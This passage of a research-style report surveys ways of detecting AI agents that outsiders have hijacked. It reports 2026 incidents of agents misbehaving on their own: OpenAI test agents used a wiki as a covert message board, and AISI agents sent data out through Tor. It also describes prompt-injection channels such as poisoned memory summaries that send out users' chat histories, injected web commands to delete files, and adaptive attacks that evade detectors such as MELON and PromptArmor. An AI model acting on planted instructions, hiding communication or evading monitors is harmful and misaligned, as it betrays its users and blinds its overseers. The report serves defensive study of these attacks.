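A defender can look at where the agent connects, when it acts, which files change, and where an instruction came from. How much each reveals depends on the channel the outsider uses to control the agent. The comparison includes altered memory and scheduled tasks, which are strictly speaking forms of persistence, because outsiders use them to keep other channels open.

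| Channel | Destination | Timing | File changes | Origin of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polled web page | An address that recurs although no current task needs it | Regular if a timer triggers it, otherwise often at the start of a session | Usually a saved line with the address | Text on the page, by someone outside the firm |
| Altered memory | None until the agent acts on the note | Effects in later sessions, perhaps months later | A new or edited memory entry | An email or page that the agent read earlier |
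| Scheduled task | Whatever the task contacts | Fixed times, including nights and weekends | A new task or an edited checklist | A task that no user or administrator requested |
| Inbox | The firm's usual mail service | Unusual action soon after a message arrives | Often none | A message whose sender had no right to ask |
| Public message board | A site where the agent writes as well as reads | Posts before, during or after a task | Often none on the agent's machine | Posts by strangers or other agents |
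| Approved service | A permitted site, but an unfamiliar account or page on it | May match normal use | Perhaps a saved address or account name | Content from an account unrelated to the firm's work |

No single log covers all of this. A firewall records destinations and times, but encryption normally hides the particular page, so a visit to an outsider's message on GitHub looks like any other visit to GitHub. If the model vendor's servers do the browsing, as with ChatGPT, the firm's firewall doesn't record the visit. The agent's record of tool calls should contain the full address, which is one reason some detectors watch those calls. An investigator also needs the prompt to find out why the agent went there. Rehberger recommends logging prompts, watching configuration files for unexpected changes, and keeping an inventory of which agents run where.

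#### Altered memory

An attack on an agent can take effect long after it is planted. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, from Palo Alto Networks' security research arm, Unit 42, describes an October 2025 experiment with a travel assistant built on Amazon's Bedrock Agents service. With its memory feature on, the assistant summarises each session when it ends, and the summary becomes part of its instructions in later sessions. The researchers got it to read a web page whose hidden text ended up in the summary. During that session the user saw only ordinary answers about national parks, because the text targeted the summary and not the conversation. In later sessions the assistant quietly sent the user's conversation history to an outside server.

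Developers can keep such memories for up to 365 days. If a firm deletes its session logs after 30 days, it could find a malicious note in the memory and have no record of the page it came from. A simple precaution is to store each entry's source with it. Unit 42 had left Amazon's prompt-attack filter off, and Amazon told the researchers that turning it on gives effective protection. Even with the filter on, a firm would want the record of sources in case an attack gets through.

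#### Approved services and inboxes

Firms often restrict an agent to a list of approved sites. OpenAI had a similar restriction in ChatGPT when Rehberger built his first control channel, but it allowed GitHub. It also allowed Microsoft's cloud storage, which he used to get data out by reading the requests that arrived at his own storage account. A defender who looks only at the domain would see two reputable companies. The account name is more informative, because a firm that uses cloud storage knows which accounts are its own.

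Control through an inbox is even harder to detect, because the office assistant collects an outsider's emailed orders from the same mail service that brings the firm's invoices and client requests. The assistant connects to no new destination and may not change any files. The remaining evidence is that it did something unusual just after reading a particular message, and that the sender had no authority to ask for it. If the assistant replies by email, the recipient's address is also evidence, though weak, because businesses often write to new addresses.

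#### Two cases without an outsider

Two incidents from 2026 provide evidence about network traces, although neither was a hijacking, since no outsider directed the agents. OpenAI's test agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki, using parts of it as a message board, and two outside researchers discovered the activity in late August, according to Outlook Business. OpenAI called this misalignment, Fortune (2026) reported. In July, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The agents were trying to solve a task the Institute had set.

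The wiki's public record let people with no access to OpenAI's logs find the activity months later. Risky Bulletin points out that it was odd for the Institute's agents to use Tor, an anonymity network, when the Institute had already given them internet access. An outsider's control channel could leave either trace. A defender who finds one has good reason to stop the agent and investigate, but can't yet tell whether anyone hijacked it.

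### Why regular check-ins are weak evidence

Even when it is healthy, the office assistant runs its checks every half hour, day and night, so the firm's firewall records contact with both the model vendor and the mail service at least 48 times a day.

Suppose a malicious email gets the assistant to add a line to its checklist telling it to read a certain web page at every check. The firewall then starts to record contact with another site, also every half hour. A detector that looks for regular contact would flag the assistant both before and after the email. If the outsider sends further orders by email instead, the firewall records no new site.

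In an example with invented numbers, the firm's IT contractor looks after 200 such assistants for various clients, and an outsider took control of one this morning. A detector that looks for regular contact flags 95% of hijacked assistants, but also 90% of healthy ones, because they all run on timers. The contractor gets about 180 alarms. Each alarm has about a 0.5% chance of pointing to the hijacked assistant, which is hardly better than picking an assistant at random.

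What matters is how much more often a sign appears in hijacked agents than in healthy ones. In terms of odds, the calculation is:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (share of hijacked agents flagged ÷ share of healthy agents flagged)

For regular contact, the fraction is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so an alert barely changes the odds. Suppose the contractor gets an alert whenever a checklist changes without a matching request from the client's staff. If this flags 90% of hijacked assistants and 2% of healthy ones, the fraction is 45. There would be about five alerts, few enough to check in a morning, and each would have roughly an 18% chance of pointing to the hijacked assistant.

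Timing becomes more useful when the contractor compares an assistant's activity with its own past activity. The contractor might see in the logs that the assistant opened an email from an unknown sender during the 10:00 check, that its checklist changed a minute later, and that it has contacted a new site at every check since 10:30. Each event could be innocent. For instance, the office manager may have asked the assistant to watch prices on a supplier's site. But if nobody at the firm asked for the change, the order of events suggests that the email caused it.

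An agent that makes no regular contact with an outsider may still be hijacked. Rehberger expects hijacked agents to check in less often in future and to leave information in agreed places from time to time, as spies do with dead drops. An assistant that reads an outsider's page once a fortnight makes two or three contacts a month, too few to form a pattern. Investigators could still find the changed checklist and the email that led to it.

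### Injected text on the open web

An agent that browses the web may come across injected instructions even if nobody has targeted its owner. In April 2026, Google reported on a search for such text in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Its researchers first looked for familiar phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. They then had the Gemini model judge the intent of each passage and whether it looked out of place on the page, and people reviewed the results.

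Most of the initial matches were harmless, because many pages that contain injected prompts are research papers or articles about prompt injection. For example, Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, opens with a warning to AI agents not to follow the malicious examples further down. A search for instructions addressed to AI could easily flag this warning.

Among the genuine cases, Google found pranks, attempts to promote a business, requests that AI summaries include useful context, and text meant to keep agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finished loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands to delete a user's files. These were mostly crude, and many looked like experiments by individual website owners. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

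Unit 42 examined pages found in its own security monitoring. The most common aim was irrelevant output, such as making an agent produce nonsense (28.6%), followed by data destruction (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). Most pages (75.8%) contained a single injected prompt. One scam advertisement contained 24 attempts to get an AI reviewer to approve it, with the methods labelled in the page's code.

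Unit 42 describes these attacks as "actively weaponized", which sounds more alarming than Google's account. Much of the difference arises because Unit 42 grades an attack by what its author seems to want, so a hidden instruction to delete an agent's database counts as critical whether or not any agent would obey it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which the scam advertisement's method had worked against a live ad-checking system. Google judged that its own example of a file-deleting command was unlikely to succeed.

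Some attacks seem more purposeful. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the security company Zscaler documented two campaigns whose operators raised their pages' search rankings so that agents would find them. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service.

Neither Google nor Unit 42 gives the share of all web pages that contain malicious instructions. Google reported a 32% rise but didn't publish the starting number, and the archive it searched leaves out most social media. It also searched for known phrases, so it would tend to miss an instruction worded as a polite, ordinary business request. Nobody can use these figures to estimate how likely an agent is to meet an injected instruction in a day's browsing.

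The Unit 42 and Google reports provide even less information about lasting control. Unit 42's list of attackers' aims has no category for it, and Google's scan counted injected text without testing what any agent did after reading it. If attackers used a page as a control channel, its hidden instructions might change between monthly snapshots, but Google didn't report looking for such changes. Microsoft's report on planted memories is still the best evidence that anyone attempts persistence outside the laboratory, but the companies that planted them wanted to be recommended and didn't need to send further orders.

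## Detecting a takeover from the agent's actions

Operators need detection because prevention keeps failing. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

Network and file traces can reveal a takeover, but the agent's tool calls are usually more directly connected to the harm. A detector can check each call before the harness runs it or review the records afterwards.

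Most of the tests described here used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where agents handle banking, travel, Slack messages and office work. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases, which combine those tasks with attackers' goals.

### Re-running a step with the user's task hidden

If a hidden instruction has taken over an agent, the agent's next action should depend on that instruction and hardly at all on what the user asked for. For example, an office manager might ask the assistant to summarise the morning's email when one message contains a hidden order to send the client list to a stranger. If the assistant then tries to send the list, it is probably following the hidden order rather than the manager's request. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) based a test on this idea in *MELON*.

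1. The assistant reads the email and requests its next tool call. MELON holds the call.
2. MELON gives the same emails to a second run of the same model, but replaces the manager's request with a neutral one: summarise this text, and carry out any instructions in it.
3. MELON saves every tool call that the second run requests, at this step and at earlier ones. The second run has no other work to do, so it may reach the attacker's task sooner.
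4. MELON compares the held call with the saved ones and looks for a similar meaning. For emails it compares only the recipients.
5. If it finds a match, it stops the agent.

If both runs try to send something to the same stranger, the manager's request can't be the reason, because the second run never received it.

With GPT-4o as the agent's model, MELON cut the average success rate of four standard attacks from 16% to 0.24%. The second run roughly doubles the cost of model calls but adds little delay, because it can run alongside the first. MELON also stopped some legitimate work, reducing the share of tasks the agent completed with no attack under way from 80% to 68%.

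The reported false-alarm rate is 9.28%, or nine of the 97 ordinary tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to do whatever an outside source asked, such as working through a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues regard these as security risks rather than errors. That is reasonable for a stranger's website, but the office assistant's job is to act on outside requests. If a client emails for another copy of the March invoice, the neutral run would probably try to send it too, and MELON would raise an alarm. To tell legitimate requests from risky ones, a detector would need a record of what the firm wanted done, which agents rarely keep.

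Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that got through. In 73% of them, the attacker wanted the agent to write something, such as text persuading the user to make an expensive purchase, so there was no tool call to compare. Determined attackers succeed much more often. Nasr and colleagues beat MELON 76% of the time with an automated search that used no information about how MELON worked, and 95% of the time when the search used that information. The successful text did not trigger the attack when the agent's task was to summarise.

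MELON's full title calls it a "provable defense". The proof covers a version that repeats the test with *n* different neutral prompts and averages the results. Its chance of error is at most exp(−2*n*(θ − μ)²), where θ is the alarm threshold and μ is the average similarity score for tasks of that kind. With 100 prompts, a threshold of 0.5 and an average of 0.3 for healthy tasks, the limit is about 0.03%. (The paper gives 0.018%, which doesn't follow from its own formula.) But the formula assumes that errors are independent across repetitions, and an attack that fools one run of a model could easily fool the other 99. The operator would also have to pay for a hundred extra runs at every step.

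*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether commands in outside text caused an agent's tool call. It re-runs the agent with the same user task, but rewrites the outside text to weaken any commands while preserving the facts. If the agent no longer requests the same tool call, the commands probably caused it, and AttriGuard blocks the call. The re-run replays the agent's earlier steps exactly, so that the two runs don't differ for unrelated reasons. AttriGuard stopped every attack in the standard tests, using about twice the usual number of tokens. When attackers knew how it worked and could keep trying, they succeeded 6.6% of the time against an agent using Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against the other defences in the same test.

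That is a large improvement, but He and colleagues exclude the case that caused problems for MELON. AttriGuard isn't designed to protect a user who tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that a stranger can edit.

### Learning normal sequences of tool calls

An operator can also compare an agent's current actions with its past ones. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) did this using only the logs of a gateway, the software that passes requests between an agent and its tools. The logs show which tools the agent called, in what order, and with what inputs and outputs, so the method works even if the operator can't see the agent's prompts.

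TraceAegis uses an agent's past runs to establish the usual order of its tool calls, and divides each run into short units. A language model then summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs. For example, a clinic's triage agent sends patients with knee or arm pain to orthopaedics. TraceAegis checks whether each unit in a new run has occurred before and, if so, whether its conditions hold. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would fail the second check, even though its tool calls were in the usual order.

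To test TraceAegis, Liu and colleagues built a triage agent and a purchasing agent and collected 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs of each. With its best-performing model, TraceAegis caught 96% of the triage agent's abnormal runs, and the published figures imply about 10 false alarms in 300 normal runs, or 3.3%. It caught 93% of the purchasing agent's abnormal runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 6%.

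They also tried the detector at a technology company whose own testers were attacking an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. It caught 132 of the 140 runs in which the testers had disrupted the agent's usual sequence of steps. In one attack, a planted configuration file made the agent write its report before checking its findings on running code. The agent took each of these steps every day, so a detector that examined steps one at a time would have found little unusual.

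All these agents follow fairly fixed workflows, but the office assistant may answer a client, file a contract and book a train one morning and follow a different order the next. TraceAegis also keeps every relationship between tools that it learns, so if an outsider was already steering the agent when the logs were collected, it treats the outsider's sequence of tool calls as normal.

New tools can also cause false alarms. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained a small neural network on the order of agents' tool calls. It raised false alarms on 4.5% of normal runs when its training had covered all the tools. When they hid the tools' names, as if every tool were new, the rate rose to 73.7%. Hiding some names at random during training kept it between about 5% and 7%, so developers who anticipate the problem can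 fix much of it.

#### Detectors that learn the test

Responders need to know not only whether a run went wrong, but also which email started it and which actions followed. In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a small model to label each step of a logged run as normal, as the point where an injection entered, as hijacked, or as an injection that the agent resisted. They used AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic runs. DriftNet found the exact entry point in 98.7% of hijacked runs and raised no alarm on any of 218 runs in which the agent had resisted an attack. It flagged 2.9% of normal runs designed to look suspicious.

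Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt the detector from its description because its code was not public. Their version scored 0.998 on AgentDrift but 0.481 on runs from AgentDojo, where guessing would score 0.5. Every other detector they trained on AgentDrift also did no better than guessing on AgentDojo.

The likely reason is that a detector could score well on the synthetic runs by learning how they were generated. A detector that only counted words scored 0.999 on AgentDrift. The software that generated the data used different templates for normal and hijacked runs, so the text "2026", for example, appeared in 74% of normal training runs and under 5% of hijacked ones. Another detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic runs, flagged 66.7% of harmless data, according to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026).

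### A second model as judge

A language model can spot some patterns that a fixed rule would miss, so several systems use one as a detector. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts a second model between the tools and the agent. This model checks each tool result for injected instructions and identifies any passage that contains one. PromptArmor deletes the passage and lets the agent continue. It therefore responds to attempted takeovers before the agent can act on them, including attempts the agent would have ignored.

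With GPT-4.1 as the judge, PromptArmor missed 0.13% of contaminated tool results and flagged 0.56% of clean ones. No attack in the standard test succeeded, whereas attackers could achieve 55% of their goals without a defence. GPT-3.5 did much worse as the judge, missing 15.74% and wrongly flagging 11.24%, even after the researchers added a definition of prompt injection to its instructions. PromptArmor requires one extra model call for every tool result.

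To test PromptArmor against adaptive attackers, Shi and colleagues used only software that automatically varies attack templates, and 0.34% of those attacks succeeded. An injection described by He and colleagues got past PromptArmor by presenting the theft of a company's Slack messages as a routine step after a new colleague joins. If the judge mistakes the client's request for an attack, the assistant keeps working without ever seeing the request, and nobody knows that the client is still waiting for an invoice.

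AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's LlamaFirewall security software, judges the agent's actions. It gives a model the user's request and the actions so far, and prompts it to decide whether the latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set. It leaves out the tool results, so an attacker can't address that model directly through a malicious email. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck's prompt on Claude Sonnet 5.5, the most recent model in any of these tests, and on an open model, Llama 3.3.

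| Judge and data | Hijacked runs flagged | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.3, AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.3, AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% |

Unlike the detectors trained on AgentDrift, the judge worked on both collections, which suggests that comparing actions with the user's request gets closer to what makes a run a hijacking. Sonnet 5.5 also flagged only 6.3% of the AgentDojo runs in which an attack had failed. Its false-alarm rate, however, was eight times higher on one collection than on the other, with the same model and the same prompt. (Some of the AgentDojo alarms were not judgements at all. Sonnet 5.5 sometimes refused to answer, and the software counts a refusal as an alarm.)

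The judge was a recent model, but the AgentDojo recordings it judged come from models released in 2024 and early 2025. One version of GPT-4o accounts for 81% of the hijacked runs. A stronger agent might resist the crude attacks in these recordings and be hijacked only by ones that look like ordinary business, which would be harder for the judge to detect.

### Traps in the agent's tool list

A bank can put a marked bundle of notes in the till that no cashier has any reason to hand over. Rassul and Rashid (2026), in *AgentShield*, applied the same idea to an agent's tools in May 2026. (Operators can also use decoys to catch other people's agents, which is a different job.) AgentShield checks every tool call in three ways before the tool runs:

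- It adds three fake tools to the agent's list, with names such as "exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server". They return an error and do nothing else. No ordinary task needs them, so a call to one signals a takeover.
- It plants five fake credentials, including an administrator's password and the key to an online service, and watches for them in outgoing calls.
- It compares the values in each call with lists of approved ones. A bank transfer may go only to a known account, for example, and an email only to an approved domain.

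The checks add less than 50 milliseconds to a tool call and need no extra model calls. The language of the attack doesn't affect them, because they never read the text that caused the call. The approved lists are the part that takes work, since each operator has to write its own.

Rassul and Rashid wrote 176 attack prompts in English, Kurdish, Arabic and a mixture of English and Kurdish. They ran 128 of these on four models in each of AgentDojo's four environments, for 512 runs per model. They kept the other 48 for testing attackers who know about the defence.

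| Model | Runs with an alarm | Fake-tool alarms | Approved-list alarms | Successful attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.6% | 15 | 120 | 117 of 129 (90.7%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.5% | 59 | 127 | 125 of 125 (100%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.8% | 0 | 105 | Too few to estimate |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.8% | 8 | 106 | Too few to estimate |

The alarm rates look low because most of the attacks failed to hijack the models, which left AgentShield nothing to detect. To measure false alarms, Rassul and Rashid ran all 97 ordinary tasks five times with no attack. None of the 485 runs set off an alarm, which puts the false-alarm rate below 0.79% with 95% confidence.

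The fake tool calls also gave the researchers labelled examples of hijacked runs without anyone having to review the logs. They used these examples to train a classifier on patterns such as gathering data just before sending something. The classifier performed almost as well on models and languages it had not seen in training, but the researchers tested it only on hijackings that had set off a trap.

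#### Attackers who know about the traps

In the remaining 48 attacks, some attackers knew only that a defence existed, some knew the names of the fake tools, and some knew everything about the three checks. Rassul and Rashid ran each attack three times in each of three languages on all four models, for about 1,700 runs.

AgentShield caught all 43 attacks that GPT-4o-mini followed. GPT-5-mini followed none. Among the open models, 5 of the 17 successful attacks on Llama 3.3 and 2 of the 24 on DeepSeek-V3 evaded every check. All seven misses had simple causes. Llama sometimes put spaces in a bank account number, so an exact comparison failed to match it, and DeepSeek put stolen credentials into a password-change field that AgentShield didn't check.

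#### How far to trust the figures

The paper's counts of successful attacks, 129 for GPT-4o-mini and 125 for GPT-5-mini, don't match the success rates in its comparison with another defence. There, the rates for unprotected agents are 10.0% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.0% for GPT-5-mini, which over 512 runs would be about 51 successful attacks and none.

Rassul and Rashid define an attack as successful when the agent carries out the attacker's action. They describe the 129 and 125 as attacks whose instructions the agent followed, but do not say how they counted these. They may have used a looser definition for these larger numbers, such as the agent taking any step the attacker wanted. If they treated an alarm as evidence that the agent had followed the instructions, a detection rate near 100% would be almost guaranteed. Until someone recounts the runs, 90.7% and 100% are weak evidence of how many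 real takeovers AgentShield would catch.

The breakdown by type of check has similar problems. The text describes fake tools as the main signal on GPT-5-mini, but the approved lists fired more than twice as often. It attributes the Llama alarms to fake credentials alone, although the table lists 105 from approved lists, and the paper says elsewhere that the fake credentials never fired in the standard tests. According to the table, fake tools fired in at most 82 of 2,048 runs. The paper therefore has much more evidence about approved lists, an old and sensible precaution, than about traps.

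The paper claims that agents called the fake tools 87 times even after the attacker's text had warned them about the trap, but this figure can't show how well the warnings worked. The same number is given as the total for all the adaptive attacks, and the paper's example of a low-knowledge attack asks the agent to run a fake tool by name.

The false-alarm result is better supported but applies more narrowly than it seems to. It comes from GPT-4o-mini alone, and the 485 runs are five repeats of the same 97 tasks. Because a task that passes once will tend to pass again, the same statistical method can be applied to just the 97 different tasks, which gives an upper bound of 3.8% on the false-alarm rate. The tasks also stay within a small simulated world, where the approved lists can be complete. The office assistant writes to new people every week, so an approved list would either trigger alarms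 about them or be loose enough to let a stranger through.

The adaptive tests also produced few successful attacks. The detector caught all 43 on GPT-4o-mini, but with so few attacks, its long-run miss rate could still be as high as about 8%. No attacks succeeded on GPT-5-mini, the newest model in the study, so there was nothing to detect. Rassul and Rashid also tried a second benchmark, but fewer than 1% of its attacks succeeded, too few to test the detector well.

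AgentShield's most important gap, which the paper acknowledges, is that an attacker who uses only real tools, approved recipients and permitted values sets off none of its checks. For example, if an outsider has taken over the mailbox of a client on the approved list, AgentShield would let the assistant send the outsider anything.

### Sensing the machine from outside

All these methods need a truthful record of what the agent did. An attacker who gets an agent to run malware may gain control of the whole computer, and can then edit the logs or switch off the monitoring. In *ClawGuard*, Gan, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence such an attacker can't alter.

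Computers give off faint radio signals as current flows through their processors and memory. An agent's actions last several seconds, and each involves a different mix of calculation, memory use, disk activity and waiting. Compressing a log file therefore produces a different signal from searching a database. ClawGuard records these signals with two radio receivers near the computer, corrects them for changes in temperature, and tries to recognise what the machine is doing. The receivers run no software on the computer, so malware there can't alter their recordings.

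Gan and colleagues collected 12,232 recordings covering 16 normal and 22 malicious actions. In the main test, ClawGuard detected every attack, with a false-alarm rate of 1.16%. In another test, with a different pair of radio frequencies and only some of the malicious actions, it detected 90.3% of attacks. They changed frequencies because the signal at one of the original two partly reflected the processor adjusting its own speed, which would have made the results look better than they were.

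Each computer needs its own calibration, and the system became unreliable when it had to tell many actions apart. Gan and colleagues also want to compare the observed actions with the agent's intended plan, which the monitor would receive through a separate channel, but they have not tested this at scale. The system would probably miss some hijackings, because emailing an invoice to a stranger should produce much the same signal as emailing it to a client. The receivers have to be near the machine, so the method might suit a bank's own server room but cannot help a firm whose assistant runs on a rented cloud server.

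### One hijacked task in 10,000

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent tasks a day and an outsider hijacks one of them. The upper bound on AgentShield's false alarm rate is 0.79% of healthy tasks, which would mean about 79 false alarms a day. MELON's rate of 9.28% would mean about 928. Even if both detectors catch the hijacked task, someone has to find it among the false alarms.

The odds calculation for regular check-ins also applies here. Written as a share, it is:

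share of alarms that are real = (*h* × *c*) ÷ (*h* × *c* + (1 − *h*) × *f*)

Here *h* is the share of tasks that are hijacked, *c* is the share of hijackings the detector catches, and *f* is its false-alarm rate. When *h* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *c*. Catching every hijacking instead of nine in ten would add one real alarm every ten days, while halving MELON's false-alarm rate would remove 464 false alarms every day.

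| Detector and test | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms, if it catches the hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentShield, upper bound | 0.79% | 79 | 1 in 80 |
| TraceAegis, triage agent | 3.3% | 333 | 1 in 334 |
| AlignmentCheck with Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 3.8% | 380 | 1 in 381 |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1, ten tool results per task | 5.5% | 546 | 1 in 547 |
| MELON with GPT-4o | 9.28% | 928 | 1 in 929 |
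| AlignmentCheck with Sonnet 5.5, AgentDrift | 31.3% | 3,130 | 1 in 3,131 |

PromptArmor reports a false alarm rate of 0.56% per tool result, which looks better than most, but the rate per task is higher when a task involves several results. With ten results and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9944¹⁰, or about 5.5%.

The table can't be used to rank the detectors because they were tested on different tasks. AgentShield's row uses the highest false-alarm rate compatible with its data, and the true rate could be much lower. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%. Showing that with the same statistical method would take about 38,000 different normal tasks with no false alarms. MELON's row depends on how often users tell an agent to follow outside instructions, so a company whose users never do this might see few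 false alarms, and the office assistant's firm might see more than the table suggests.

Computer security researchers have long known that when attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Abbasi and colleagues trace this problem to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson on intrusion detection, but found that recent research on agents largely ignores it. In the eleven evaluations they audited, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test data, and none of the evaluations varied that share. In TraceAegis's best result, from a test where half the runs were abnormal, 97% of its alarms were right. If one task in 10,000 were hijacked, about 0.3% of the same detector's alarms would be right.

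The share of alarms that are correct also depends on the agent's normal work. For one of their simpler detectors, Abbasi and colleagues assumed that 2% of runs were hijacked. About 12% of its alarms were then correct if all the healthy runs were plainly innocent, but only 4% if all of them looked suspicious, as a legitimate transfer to an unfamiliar account might. A payments department would therefore see a larger share of false alarms than a team that only summarises documents, even with the same software and the same number of attacks.

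The rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, because nobody has measured how often outsiders hijack working agents. If the rate were one in 100, the detector with 79 false alarms would also raise up to 100 correct ones, and reviewing every alarm would be well worth the time.

### Acting on an alarm

If a person needs ten minutes to check an alarm, 79 false alarms a day take about 13 hours to check, and 928 take about 155. Companies facing the larger number will be tempted to automate their response. If their software shuts down an agent at every alarm, it would interrupt 928 healthy tasks to stop one hijacking. An outsider could also set off alarms by sending emails that look like attacks, causing the company to shut down its own agents.

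The response should therefore depend on how strong the signal is and how much damage a mistake would do. Holding a single tool call causes little disruption. If the assistant tries to email the client list to a new address, the software can ask the office manager to confirm it through a channel the agent can't access, such as a message to a separate phone. A false alarm then takes the manager a few seconds. This works only if there are just a few requests a day, because people who have to approve dozens of harmless ones soon stop reading them.

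If an agent uses a fake credential or calls a fake tool with an obviously malicious name, that can justify stopping it automatically, since legitimate work should never involve either. AgentShield also raises an alarm for an unapproved recipient, but this is much weaker evidence, and operators would do well not to let it trigger the same response.

Combining detectors can reduce false alarms, but by how much depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose a company acts only when both AgentShield and MELON raise an alarm. If their errors were independent, the false-alarm rate would be 0.79% × 9.28%, or 0.07%, which is about seven a day. If every task that wrongly triggered AgentShield also triggered MELON, there would be 79 a day. Some overlap seems likely, because an agent whose user tells it to follow a to-do list on a website may well email someone new. Requiring two alarms also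 lets more attacks through. If each detector independently caught 90% of hijackings, the pair would catch 81%.

A company could instead act when either detector raises an alarm, which catches more hijackings but produces more false alarms. It would be cheaper to run the approved lists and traps on everything, and add a second run or a judge only when they raise an alarm. The second detector would then never examine hijackings that the lists and traps miss, so it may be better to use it on every action that can't be undone, even without an alarm.

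Pairs of detectors that check different things are the most promising. MELON could catch an agent sending files to an approved client on a stranger's orders, which AgentShield can't. An attacker could evade MELON with text that has no harmful effect during a summary, but would still have to get past AgentShield's approved lists. The benefit of combining them remains a plausible guess, because Rassul and Rashid compared only the two systems' published figures and didn't run them together. Nasr and colleagues found that adding more filters didn't solve the underlying problem, because their attacks also got past combinations. They still consider detectors useful against less skilled attackers.

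An operator can learn how a detector behaves on its own agents by running it for a few weeks without acting on its alarms. Abbasi and colleagues recommend checking alarm thresholds on local traffic in this way before relying on them. But raising the threshold until the number of alarms is manageable isn't enough. When they adjusted thresholds on 200 unlabelled runs of an unfamiliar kind, one detector then caught only 12% to 27% of the hijackings. An operator should therefore also stage harmless hijackings, such as a planted email that asks the assistant to write to a test address, and count how many the detector still catches.

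## Deciding whose intention an action served

An alarm shows that an action was unusual, but the operator still has to find out why the agent took it. Suppose the office assistant emailed a client's contract to an address nobody at the firm recognises. Two minutes earlier, it had opened a stranger's email whose last paragraph asked it to copy contracts to that address "for archiving". This looks like a hijacking, but the office manager had also told the assistant a week before to keep the firm's outside archive up to date, and the IT contractor had put an archive address in a configuration file.

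The firm's mail log records this in one line, which gives the account, recipient, attachment and time. People tend to read into such a line whether the assistant had permission to send the file, whether the firm wanted it sent, and what caused the assistant to send it, but the answer to one question doesn't settle the others. When a client asks for another copy of the March invoice, the assistant has permission to send it and the firm is happy for it to do so, even though a request from outside the firm caused the action. The assistant sent the contract with the same permission and from the same account, but perhaps against everyone's wishes.

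### What permission checks leave out

High-performance computing centres, where many researchers share one very large computer, have mature controls on who may do what. Agents there now read the logs of failed jobs, repair scripts and resubmit the jobs under a researcher's account. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) describes a researcher who belongs to projects A and B and asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed. If someone has planted instructions in the job's log, the agent may read project B's data or launch an unrelated job, and the system will record only permitted activity by a legitimate user.

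Li compares what the usual controls establish with what an investigator of such a case would need to know.

| Control | What it establishes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Login and identity checks | Who the user is | Whether the action began with the user's request or with planted text |
| File permissions and access zones | What the account may open | Whether the current task has anything to do with those files |
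| Scheduler accounting and quotas | How much computing the account used | Whether the user asked for that use |
| Separation between users | That one user's work stays apart from another's | Redirection inside a single user's session |
| Monitoring of files and network traffic | Data moving through the channels it covers | Data leaving by an approved route, such as a normal call to the model |
| Logs of the agent's actions | What the agent chose to do | Whether the choice followed the task or an attacker's text |

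The first five rows show whether the action was permitted. The last row is more worrying for the office assistant's firm, because even a complete list of tool calls doesn't show what the firm wanted or why the agent acted.

Li's paper sets out the threat and a plan for a benchmark, TaskBound, which was still under development in July 2026, but it reports no attack results. Each test would pair a user's task with a written policy on what that task allows, and software would check automatically for violations, including silent changes to scientific parameters. The design follows AgentDojo in measuring both whether the agent finishes its work and whether an attack redirects it. Until someone runs the benchmark, nobody knows how often planted text would redirect agents on these machines. The argument about the controls doesn't depend on that number, because a file permission has no field for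 the reason someone opened the file.

Li proposes recording the scope of each task when it starts and keeping a source label on every piece of text. The labelling is mostly engineering. Recording the scope is harder, and Li leaves open how a scientist should state the limits of exploratory work, a problem shared by a firm that tells its assistant to "handle the inbox".

### Outside text that the owner wanted the agent to use

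Deciding whose intention an action served requires asking what the owner wanted as well as what caused the action. A stranger's text can cause an action without making it the stranger's.

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) shows why this fails. A user tells an agent to send money to Alice but doesn't give her account number, so the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The transfer now depends on text from the tool, but the user still chose Alice, and supplying her account number doesn't give the tool authority to change the recipient.

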